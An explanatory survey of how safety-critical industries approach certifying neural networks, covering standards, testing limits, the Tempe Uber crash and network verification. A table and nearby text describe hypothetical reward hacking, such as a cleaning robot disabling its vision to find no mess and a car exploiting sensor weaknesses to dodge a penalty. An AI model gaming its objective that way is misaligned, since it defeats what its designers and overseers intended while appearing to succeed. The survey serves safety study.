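# Machine Learning Safety Surveys from Dependable-Systems and Autonomous-Vehicle Engineering

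## Safety engineering, certification and neural networks

Since about 2016, engineers who work on cars, aircraft and industrial machines have published review papers on how to show that a product containing a neural network is safe enough to enter service. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Networks do well at tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rules, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. These industries have decades of practice in approving ordinary software, and much of the surveys' discussion is about how poorly that practice suits neural networks. Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Certification is an authority's acceptance of that evidence before the product enters service.

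### Hazard, risk and integrity level

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its environment. If an automatic emergency brake fires for no reason on a motorway, the sudden braking is a hazard because it could kill someone if a lorry is close behind, even though it would do no harm on an empty road. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers use the risk to derive an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously a function must be developed. Steering, for example, needs more rigorous development than seat heating because a fault in it is more dangerous.

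The surveys repeatedly cite three standards. IEC 61508 covers safety functions in electrical, electronic and programmable equipment across industry, and defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). ISO 26262 adapts it to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers rate how badly a hazardous event could injure people, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver could control the car, and these ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. DO-178C governs aircraft software. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and a separate safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems determines the level. The American and European aviation authorities both accept DO-178C as the means of compliance for airborne software, as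 Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025).

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Jean-Claude Laprie introduced this broad term in the 1980s to avoid the narrow technical meanings that terms such as "reliability" had acquired. Machine learning authors sometimes use it more narrowly. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) treats safety as a property of the whole system and dependability as a property of one unit in it, and defines a model's dependability as its ability to minimise prediction error. A pedestrian detector with a very low error rate is dependable in this narrow sense, but the car that uses it may still be unsafe if the few errors all involve people in wheelchairs.

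### From requirement to code and back

Engineers draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. The left arm runs down from the whole vehicle or aircraft to the code. In the braking example, it might start with the safety goal that the car must not brake hard without cause. The next level down is a system requirement that two different sensors must agree before the brakes engage. Below that is a software requirement, for instance that the function shall discard a braking command when the two distance readings differ by more than a set amount. A programmer then implements this requirement in a few lines of code. The right arm runs back up as testers check the function against its software requirement, then the assembled software and hardware against the system requirement, and finally the whole car against the safety goal.

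Trace links connect the two arms. Every requirement must be linked to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code must be linked back to a requirement, so that an assessor can identify behaviour that nobody asked for.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran at least once, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the usual criteria, also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For a rule such as "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the obstacle missing, and one with only the movement missing. DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds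 decision coverage at level B and adds MC/DC at level A. The gaps matter more than the coverage figure because they expose specific problems. If the tests for all the written requirements leave a line of code unexecuted, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

The operational design domain, or ODD, lists the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry urban streets in daylight below 50 kilometres an hour. A safety claim holds only within those conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a description of the ODD was among the first things Collins Aerospace submitted when it sought approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated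 context. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each rests on something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report, a hazard analysis or a mathematical proof. ISO 26262 requires the developer to produce a safety case, whereas DO-178C sets objectives that the applicant must meet.

### How much can testing prove?

A short calculation shows why safety engineers rely on this paperwork instead of just running the system for long enough and counting the failures.

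Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that failures in different hours are independent of each other. The probability of n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Testers who have seen n clean hours want to know how high λ could still plausibly be. The usual convention is 95% confidence, which means taking the rate at which a record so clean would have had only a 5% chance:

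e^(−λn) = 0.05, and therefore λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence bound, a thousand hours without failure support no stronger claim than a failure rate below about three per thousand hours. A customary target for catastrophic failures in aviation is one per billion hours, and supporting that claim at the same confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is some 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single unit, or 34 years for ten thousand units.

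The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. They took a slightly harder target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for a single failure in testing. The wait is more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets for such equipment rarely allow more than ten copies.

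Butler and Finelli then considered possible ways to shorten the testing. One was to use reliability growth models, in which testers remove bugs, record how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the curve. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years, but a digital flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

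Redundancy looked more promising, since it works for hardware. Three teams each write a version of a program, and the versions vote on the output. If each version errs on one input in a million and the errors are independent, two versions err together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and they found far more coincident errors than it predicts. Teams working separately make mistakes on the same hard cases. Better separated teams might do better, but Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment could confirm it. For example, versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts, and a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure.

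Road vehicles have a less demanding target, because it is set by human drivers, who are far from perfect. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its formula for a record without failures is C = 1 − R^n, where R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence. With C at 95%, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This is the shortest possible test, since it assumes that no one dies. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years.

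Ten years later, one fleet has nearly driven the smaller of those distances. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But a 2026 news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by an oncoming car. With even one death on record, whoever was at fault, the same method requires roughly 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. The mileage calculation also assumes that the system does not change, but developers revise driving software all the time.

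Enough miles have been driven to assess more common harms, much as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo's own analysis reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for its human benchmark. Clubic reports that an independent study of 50 million Waymo miles by the American motor insurers' research institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. This mileage could not justify the decision to deploy the first cars, because it accumulated afterwards. Waymo calls these data retrospective validation and points to its safety case for evidence of readiness.

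### Evidence about design and process

If nobody can measure the failure rate before approval, the assessor needs other evidence. Hardware engineers can partly avoid this problem because parts wear out, so they can measure how often each kind of part fails and calculate the rate for the assembly. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the first day but cause failures only when certain inputs trigger them. The standards therefore require developers to show how they kept faults out and how thoroughly they looked for those that got in. Developers give the assessor requirements reviews, trace links, coding rules, records of every change and coverage reports alongside the test results.

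IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for safety validation at SIL 4, its top level, but it also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. Littlewood likewise argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

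The weakness of evidence about process is that it is indirect. No one has shown by measurement that software developed to level A fails less than once in a billion hours, and if Butler and Finelli are right, no one can. They accepted that, at this level, even the choice between redundancy and mathematical proof of the code has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Extensive process evidence gives an assessor good grounds to believe that competent people searched for the kinds of mistake they knew about, and for ordinary software, with its long history, those kinds are fairly well known.

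### What a neural network changes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A large network has millions of weights or more. In the standard method, supervised learning, developers collect examples together with the right answers, such as images with the pedestrians marked. The weights start out at random. The training program runs some examples through the network, computes a score for how wrong the answers are, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the score. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then measure the share of wrong answers on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. They want to know the true error, the probability of a wrong answer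 on a new case when the system is in operation, but they cannot compute it because nobody has a full description of the world in which the system will operate. The test set gives a fair estimate only if its examples and the future cases come from the same distribution. Mohseni and colleagues consider this assumption hard to maintain once a model is used outside the laboratory.

Little of the V-model applies to a trained neural network. Its left arm assumes written requirements at every level, but there is no written definition of a pedestrian that a programmer could work from. The network learns from examples instead, and what it learns may differ from what the designers intended. The V-model also assumes that a reviewer can read the code. A network's weights are numbers, and no one can identify which of them fulfil a given requirement, so requirements cannot be traced inside the network.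 Mohseni and colleagues note that designers use methods for explaining a network's output mainly to improve the model, and that no one has yet proved these methods complete enough to restore traceability. Full test coverage is too easy to achieve, because every input exercises all the units to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage, which gives no information about missing tests or unwanted behaviour. A reviewer of ordinary code can ask for every known fault to be removed, but a trained model normally makes some errors even on its own test set. Analyses of ISO 26262 examined these problems clause by clause from 2016 onwards, and the aviation field later developed a W-shaped process that gives learning its own V.

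### Surveys for certification and surveys of alignment

A survey written for certification takes the system's purpose as given, for example that a car should brake for pedestrians within a stated ODD. It sorts the literature by the evidence each method could give an assessor: whether it finds errors, bounds them or catches them in operation. It also identifies the demands of a standard that no method yet addresses. Surveys of AI alignment examine whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended. They consider capable systems that have learned the wrong goal but perform well in every test, often without a particular product, operating conditions or approving authority in view. Both kinds of survey deal with requirements that nobody could write down. Mohseni and colleagues, whose survey covers some 300 papers, describe a mismatch between "designer objectives" and "what the model actually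 learned", much as an alignment researcher would. But they classify it under design specification, and their remedies include better specified training data and smaller components with smaller tasks. Their review of related surveys mentions alignment itself in one sentence, as one of four research problems proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, alongside robustness, monitoring and external safety.

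## Why existing safety standards did not fit machine learning, 2016–2018

Most branches of engineering have their own safety rules, such as a minimum wall thickness for pressure vessels, and few authors have tried to define safety for all of them. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, needed a general definition because machine learning had no such rules. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), he defined safety as the reduction of risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a badly compressed video is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty is epistemic when the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be learned.

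Training deals with the risk and neglects the uncertainty. It looks for the model h with the lowest average loss over m examples,

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer and L is a penalty for the difference. With enough examples, this average approaches the expected loss in operation, provided that the two distributions match. Even then, rare situations may be missing from the examples, and the model's answers there depend on assumptions in the training method. The guarantee also concerns an average over endlessly many cases, whereas a hospital may use a diagnostic model on a handful of patients. Finally, L usually measures the size of an error and takes no account of who gets hurt.

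Varshney took four strategies from earlier work on safety engineering and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. The machine learning counterpart is a model simple enough for people to understand, so that they can find and remove any feature that reflects a quirk of the data. This may reduce accuracy somewhat.

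A beam has a safety margin, which Varshney calls a safety reserve, if it can bear more than its planned load. For a machine learning model h, the developer can limit the worst value of R(h,θ)/R*(θ), where θ is the unknown conditions, R is the model's risk under them and R* is the risk of the best possible model. If the best possible detector would miss 1% of pedestrians by day and 4% at night, a limit of 1.5 allows at most 1.5% by day and 6% at night, regardless of how much of the driving is at night.

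A system with safe fail remains safe when its function fails, like a train with a dead man's switch. A classifier can fail safely by giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Developers usually set it to do this near the boundary between two classes, where the model is least confident, but Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means little in regions with few training examples. He would send every rare combination of features to a person. The fourth strategy, procedural safeguards, covers measures outside the system's core function, such as audits and warnings. His examples for machine learning are tools that steer users away from faulty evaluations, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect. Mohseni and colleagues later built their taxonomy on the four strategies. Varshney's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) applied them to cyber-physical systems, in which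 software controls physical machinery.

### ISO 26262, method by method

Carmakers also have to satisfy the existing standard, ISO 26262. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed its ten parts in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* and found five areas where a learned component should be treated differently from ordinary software, one in hazard analysis and four in software development.

Some of ISO 26262 applies well to machine learning. A bad training set is a new kind of fault, but it can only produce wrong outputs for some inputs, which is how most software fails, so the existing failure analysis still applies. The standard's definition of a hazard fits less well because it covers only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who trusts a steering assistant too much and stops watching the road is in danger even though the assistant works as designed.

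Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO 26262 should require only partial specifications for perception, since a complete specification of a pedestrian may be impossible even in principle. A rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall, for example, would filter out some false detections. Salay and colleagues also wanted the standard to discourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate components for an assessor to examine, and any internal structure that researchers find in it may change when developers retrain it.

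Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the techniques ISO 26262 specifies for individual software units do not apply to learned models. Their paper is the source of the statement that about 40% of all the standard's software methods do not apply, which is too broad. Part 6 of the standard, on software, specifies 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. They sorted the 34 into those that work on a network unchanged, those that need adaptation, and those that do not apply. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because the tester does not need to see inside the network. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs adaptation. The ban on using a variable name for more than one purpose has no meaning for a network. Roughly 14 techniques do not apply, which is 18% of the 75.

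The lower percentage holds only if programmers still write the architecture as ordinary code, as Salay and colleagues assumed. With end-to-end learning, the loss would be much larger. Counting techniques also gives each one the same weight, and most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of learned models could achieve that purpose by other means. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted Part 6 requirement by requirement for supervised learning and added new requirements to fill gaps.

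### A safety argument for a camera network

Where ISO 26262's checklist fails, a developer can still argue that a system is safe by addressing the causes of hazards. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) sketched an assurance case for a network that detects objects in camera images for a collision avoidance system. The case's top claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the detector is acceptable. A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises when nothing has broken but a function's specification or performance is inadequate. ISO 26262 did not address such hazards well, and ISO 21448, a standard for them, was still in preparation.

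An assessor can check a safety claim about a neural network only against a measurable requirement. Burton and colleagues offer a template in which the network must locate people from a distance X1, with lateral accuracy X2, a false negative rate X3 and a false positive rate X4. The required values depend on the rest of the car. A car with a longer braking distance needs a camera that sees farther ahead, and the false negative rate can be higher if a second sensor catches some of the pedestrians the network misses.

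Five sub-claims support the top claim, each directed at one cause of insufficiency:

- The training data reflect the environment in which the car will drive.
- The network still performs when that environment changes.
- It behaves uniformly across critical situations, although tiny changes to an image are known to flip a network's answer.
- It does not depend on peculiarities of the computers and image filters that developers used in training.
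- It still works after changes to the vehicle, such as a different camera height.

Burton and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence: measures of training data coverage, explanations of the network's answers, uncertainty estimates, tests, and checks during operation, such as whether an object that appears in one video frame is still there in the next. The case remains an outline. X1 to X4 have no values, and no test results support the sub-claims. Burton and colleagues expect the evidence to require entirely new verification techniques, whose effectiveness would also have to be demonstrated.

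### What researchers offered and what engineers wanted

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, worked with Volvo and other Swedish companies to find out how much evidence of this kind the literature already contained. They started with 14 papers, followed citations in both directions, and ended up with 64 on verifying or analysing the safety of learning systems in vehicles, aircraft and robots. They also held six workshops with industry partners and surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017.

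The papers came in two waves: 29 from 2002 to 2007, mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, mostly about cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers could learn from aerospace engineers who had faced similar standards a decade earlier.

Researchers had mostly proposed mathematical proof, control theory and probabilistic methods. The 49 practitioners ranked probabilistic methods last and preferred simulated test cases, which 18 called extremely promising. Their main worry was robustness (correct operation despite bad inputs or difficult conditions), which 29 called extremely important. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed how to specify requirements for a learned component or how to combine it with conventional ones, although other papers in the collection had named both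 as challenges.

Workshop participants were unsure how to apply even basic parts of ISO 26262 to neural networks. They could not tell whether a network counts as a software unit or a component, or how much test coverage it would need. They also asked whether they could treat misclassifications as hardware failures, for which the standard already has numerical targets. Borg and colleagues expected that closing the gap between ISO 26262 and machine learning would take new standards rather than amendments.

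In the meantime, Borg and colleagues favoured a safety cage, a supervisor that compares each input with the training data and hands control to conventional software when the input looks too unfamiliar. Developers could build the comparatively simple cage to a high integrity level and the network to a lower one. Workshop participants had encouraged this idea, but most of them belonged to the project. The survey is also weak evidence about the industry, because Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups. Most of the 49 respondents worked in Europe, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

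### A source for both literatures

Borg and colleagues planned to sort the challenges in the papers they surveyed using a scheme from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They planned to sort the solutions using one of Varshney's schemes. Neither scheme covered the papers, so they devised their own categories.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a system that designers built for a particular task produced harmful and unexpected results. They use an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The first two arise from a wrong objective, the third from an objective that is impractical to check often, and the last two from the learning process.

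| Problem | The cleaning robot | In the engineering papers of 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Salay and colleagues: a car breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner |
| Reward hacking | Disables its vision so that it finds no mess | Salay and colleagues: a car exploits sensor weaknesses to avoid a penalty for driving too close to others |
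| Scalable oversight | Must tell rubbish from lost property but can rarely ask anyone | Borg and colleagues list it |
| Safe exploration | Experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Borg and colleagues list it |
| Distributional shift | Uses office cleaning methods on a factory floor | Burton and colleagues make it a sub-claim; Borg and colleagues file the whole paper under robustness |

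Engineers made most use of distributional shift, which concerns any trained model. Burton and colleagues considered a neural network that processes camera images and that developers finish training before the car goes on sale. Safe exploration matters less for such a network. Salay and colleagues discussed side effects and reward hacking, but attributed both to faults in the reward function, which the existing rules of ISO 26262 could accommodate.

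Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could remove such faults one at a time. A designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list every other way it could do harm. A general penalty for changing the environment also has problems. If the penalty measures the difference from the initial state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. If it measures the difference from what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the designer must decide what doing nothing means for a robot carrying a heavy box.

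To handle distributional shift, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls for a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and can detect when it does not. One method weights each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the distribution in training and p* the one in use. It assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can test without labelled data from operation. The paper also warns that a safety check that relies on a trained model can fail silently on unfamiliar data. This is a difficulty for the safety cage too, because Borg and colleagues were counting on deep learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

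Authors concerned with advanced AI took up all five of Amodei and colleagues' problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which describes AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, discusses each with examples and countermeasures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with real cases to find what their definitions overlook. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also starts its account of safety with Amodei and colleagues, and adds that software safety engineering is not enough for AI because it relies on people explicitly programming the system's control structure. Salay and colleagues had found much the same obstacle in ISO 26262. Amodei and colleagues praised engineers' formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that such work had rarely dealt with modern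 machine learning.

### Perception and design in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

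The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 44 miles an hour, the car could have stopped in roughly 41 metres within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian.

Several design decisions made this perception error worse. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it treated the pedestrian as stationary or, if a label lasted long enough, as travelling along the next lane. Checking each video frame against the one before, as Burton and colleagues had suggested, depends on keeping such a record. The designers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this.

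The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it did not alert the operator when the wait began. By the end of that second, the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Volvo's emergency braking was off because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three.

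The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed several contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Salay and colleagues had already found that the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262 did not cover driver complacency.

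Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Three of its changes do not require a more accurate network: keeping an object's track when its classification changes, braking to lessen an unavoidable collision, and leaving Volvo's system on.

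## Surveys of neural network verification, 2018–2020

Nine months after the Tempe crash, a group of British computer scientists posted a survey of methods that could help engineers certify a neural network. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, covered 202 papers, most of them from after 2017, and revised the text until 2020. They took their idea of trust from the car and aircraft industries and wrote it as an equation:

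Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation

Certification comes before the product enters service, while explanation continues throughout its life, from the user manual to formal reports on unexpected behaviour, such as the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash. Of the survey's four parts, verification and testing serve certification, interpretability serves explanation, and adversarial attack and defence contributes to both. The same group later surveyed language models in a similar way.

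Verifying a network means proving that it has some property for every input in a stated region, or finding an input for which the property fails. Butler and Finelli had shown that nobody can run a system for long enough to measure ultra-high reliability. If the property matters for safety, a proof could avoid this problem because it covers infinitely many inputs at once.

### Four properties

Much of this research responds to the discovery that tiny changes to an input can alter a network's answer. In one of the survey's examples, changing a single pixel makes a network mistake a green traffic light for a red one. Researchers therefore study an input's neighbourhood, meaning all inputs within a set distance of it. They often measure distance as the largest change to any single input number. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to about 3%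 of the full range.

Local robustness holds if the network gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, meaning that one label scores at least as high as every other label for every input in the region. Output reachability concerns the exact set of outputs that the region can produce. The interval property requires only a simple convex shape, such as a box, that contains all of those outputs and may contain others.

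The Lipschitz property limits how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest value, over all pairs of inputs in the region, of

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where f is the network's output and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs. Every output in the neighbourhood then lies within L·d of f(x). Suppose that L is 5 for each label's score and d is 0.01. No score can move by more than 0.05, so a label that leads by more than 0.1 at x stays ahead everywhere in the neighbourhood, and the network is locally robust there.

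### Bounds on a small network

Huang and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. The hidden neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. One of the survey's examples uses the input (0, 1). Its neighbourhood at distance 0.1 consists of all inputs with x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.9, 1]. With the survey's weights, the first hidden layer computes

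a = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂), which lies in [0.9, 1.4],
b = ReLU(−2x₂), which is always 0,
c = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), which lies in [0.8, 1].

The second neuron in the next layer receives 3a + 6b − 5c and fires only if this sum is positive. Interval arithmetic combines the extremes of each range, giving a lowest value of 3 × 0.9 − 5 × 1 = −2.3 and a highest value of 3 × 1.4 − 5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the neuron might fire.

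In fact it cannot. The value of a reaches 1.4 only when x₂ is 1, and c falls to 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.9, so the two can't happen together. Substituting the expressions for a and c gives 3(4x₁ + x₂) − 5(−x₁ + x₂) = 17x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 1.7 − 1.8 = −0.1.

Interval arithmetic produced an over-approximation, a range that includes every value that can occur and some that cannot. The network is safe if this range contains no unsafe values, but any unsafe values it does contain may be false alarms. In a deep network, the over-approximation usually grows from layer to layer.

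Abstract interpretation is the general theory of such approximations. It replaces the true set of values with a simpler shape and passes that shape through the network. Boxes give the result above. A zonotope is more precise because it records the source of each uncertainty. In this example, x₁ = 0.05 + 0.05p and x₂ = 0.95 + 0.05q, where p and q each range from −1 to 1. The neuron's input is then −1.05 + 0.85p − 0.1q, whose exact maximum is −0.1. In larger networks, zonotopes also lose precision at neurons whose input may be positive or negative.

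Another remedy is to split the region. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.05 for x₂ between 0.9 and 0.95, and −0.05 for the other half. Splitting the first half again gives −0.025 and −0.075, so every upper bound is now negative and the proof is complete. Computing bounds and splitting only the undecided pieces is called branch and bound.

Huang and colleagues classify verification methods by the guarantee they provide. For the largest input this neuron can receive, the guarantees would be:

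- Boolean: the input is never positive. If it could be, the method would return an example.
- Approximate: the input is at most 0.2.
- Anytime approximate: the maximum lies between −1.05, the value at the centre of the region, and 0.2. The two bounds move towards −0.1 the longer the program runs.
- Statistical: the input stays below some value, with a stated probability of error.

### Exact methods

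A ReLU neuron is linear as long as it stays on or stays off. Exact methods use this to turn the network into a set of linear problems, one for each combination of neurons that are on and off. Mixed-integer linear programming gives every neuron a switch t that is either 0 or 1. If u is the neuron's input, v its output and M a number larger than any that can occur, the constraints are

v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v ≤ u + Mt and v ≤ M(1 − t).

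The constraints force v to equal u when t = 0 and to be 0 when t = 1. A standard solver then searches for the largest or smallest possible output. In the small network, the neuron's input is always negative, so t must be 1 and the solver can skip half the cases. Bounds that are quick to compute therefore speed up exact methods too.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for an input that violates the property. It assumes that certain neurons are on or off and checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, it records the contradiction to avoid repeating the same choice, then backtracks. If it rules out every combination, it has proved the property.

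Layer-by-layer refinement searches the hidden layers as well as the input. At each layer, the program tries a finite set of small changes to the neurons' values and checks whether any of them changes the network's answer. Conditions between the layers ensure that robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at the earlier ones. The search is exhaustive only if the changes are small enough, and later work used the Lipschitz constant to determine how small they must be. The method ran on VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but required a lot of computation.

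Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Huang and colleagues concluded that existing methods either could not handle state-of-the-art networks or gave bounds that were too loose.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

The founding case for neural network verification was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks to advise an aircraft when to turn. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, with five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

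In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off neurons, too many to check one by one. Reluplex starts with the simplex method, which solves linear constraints, and ignores the ReLU functions at first. It then corrects neuron values that violate the ReLU function, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases when necessary.

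Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition includes 186 of these checks, and three tools now complete all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools prove the property in 139 cases and find a counterexample in the other 47.

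### Network sizes and properties in 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them. Like the other leading tools, it carries linear expressions through the layers and splits the cases it cannot decide, the same two remedies that worked for the small network.

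| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | Stability | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safe states stay safe | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advisory in a type of encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robustness, monotonicity, output range | 62 of 62 |
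| Object recognition from a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 178 of 200 |

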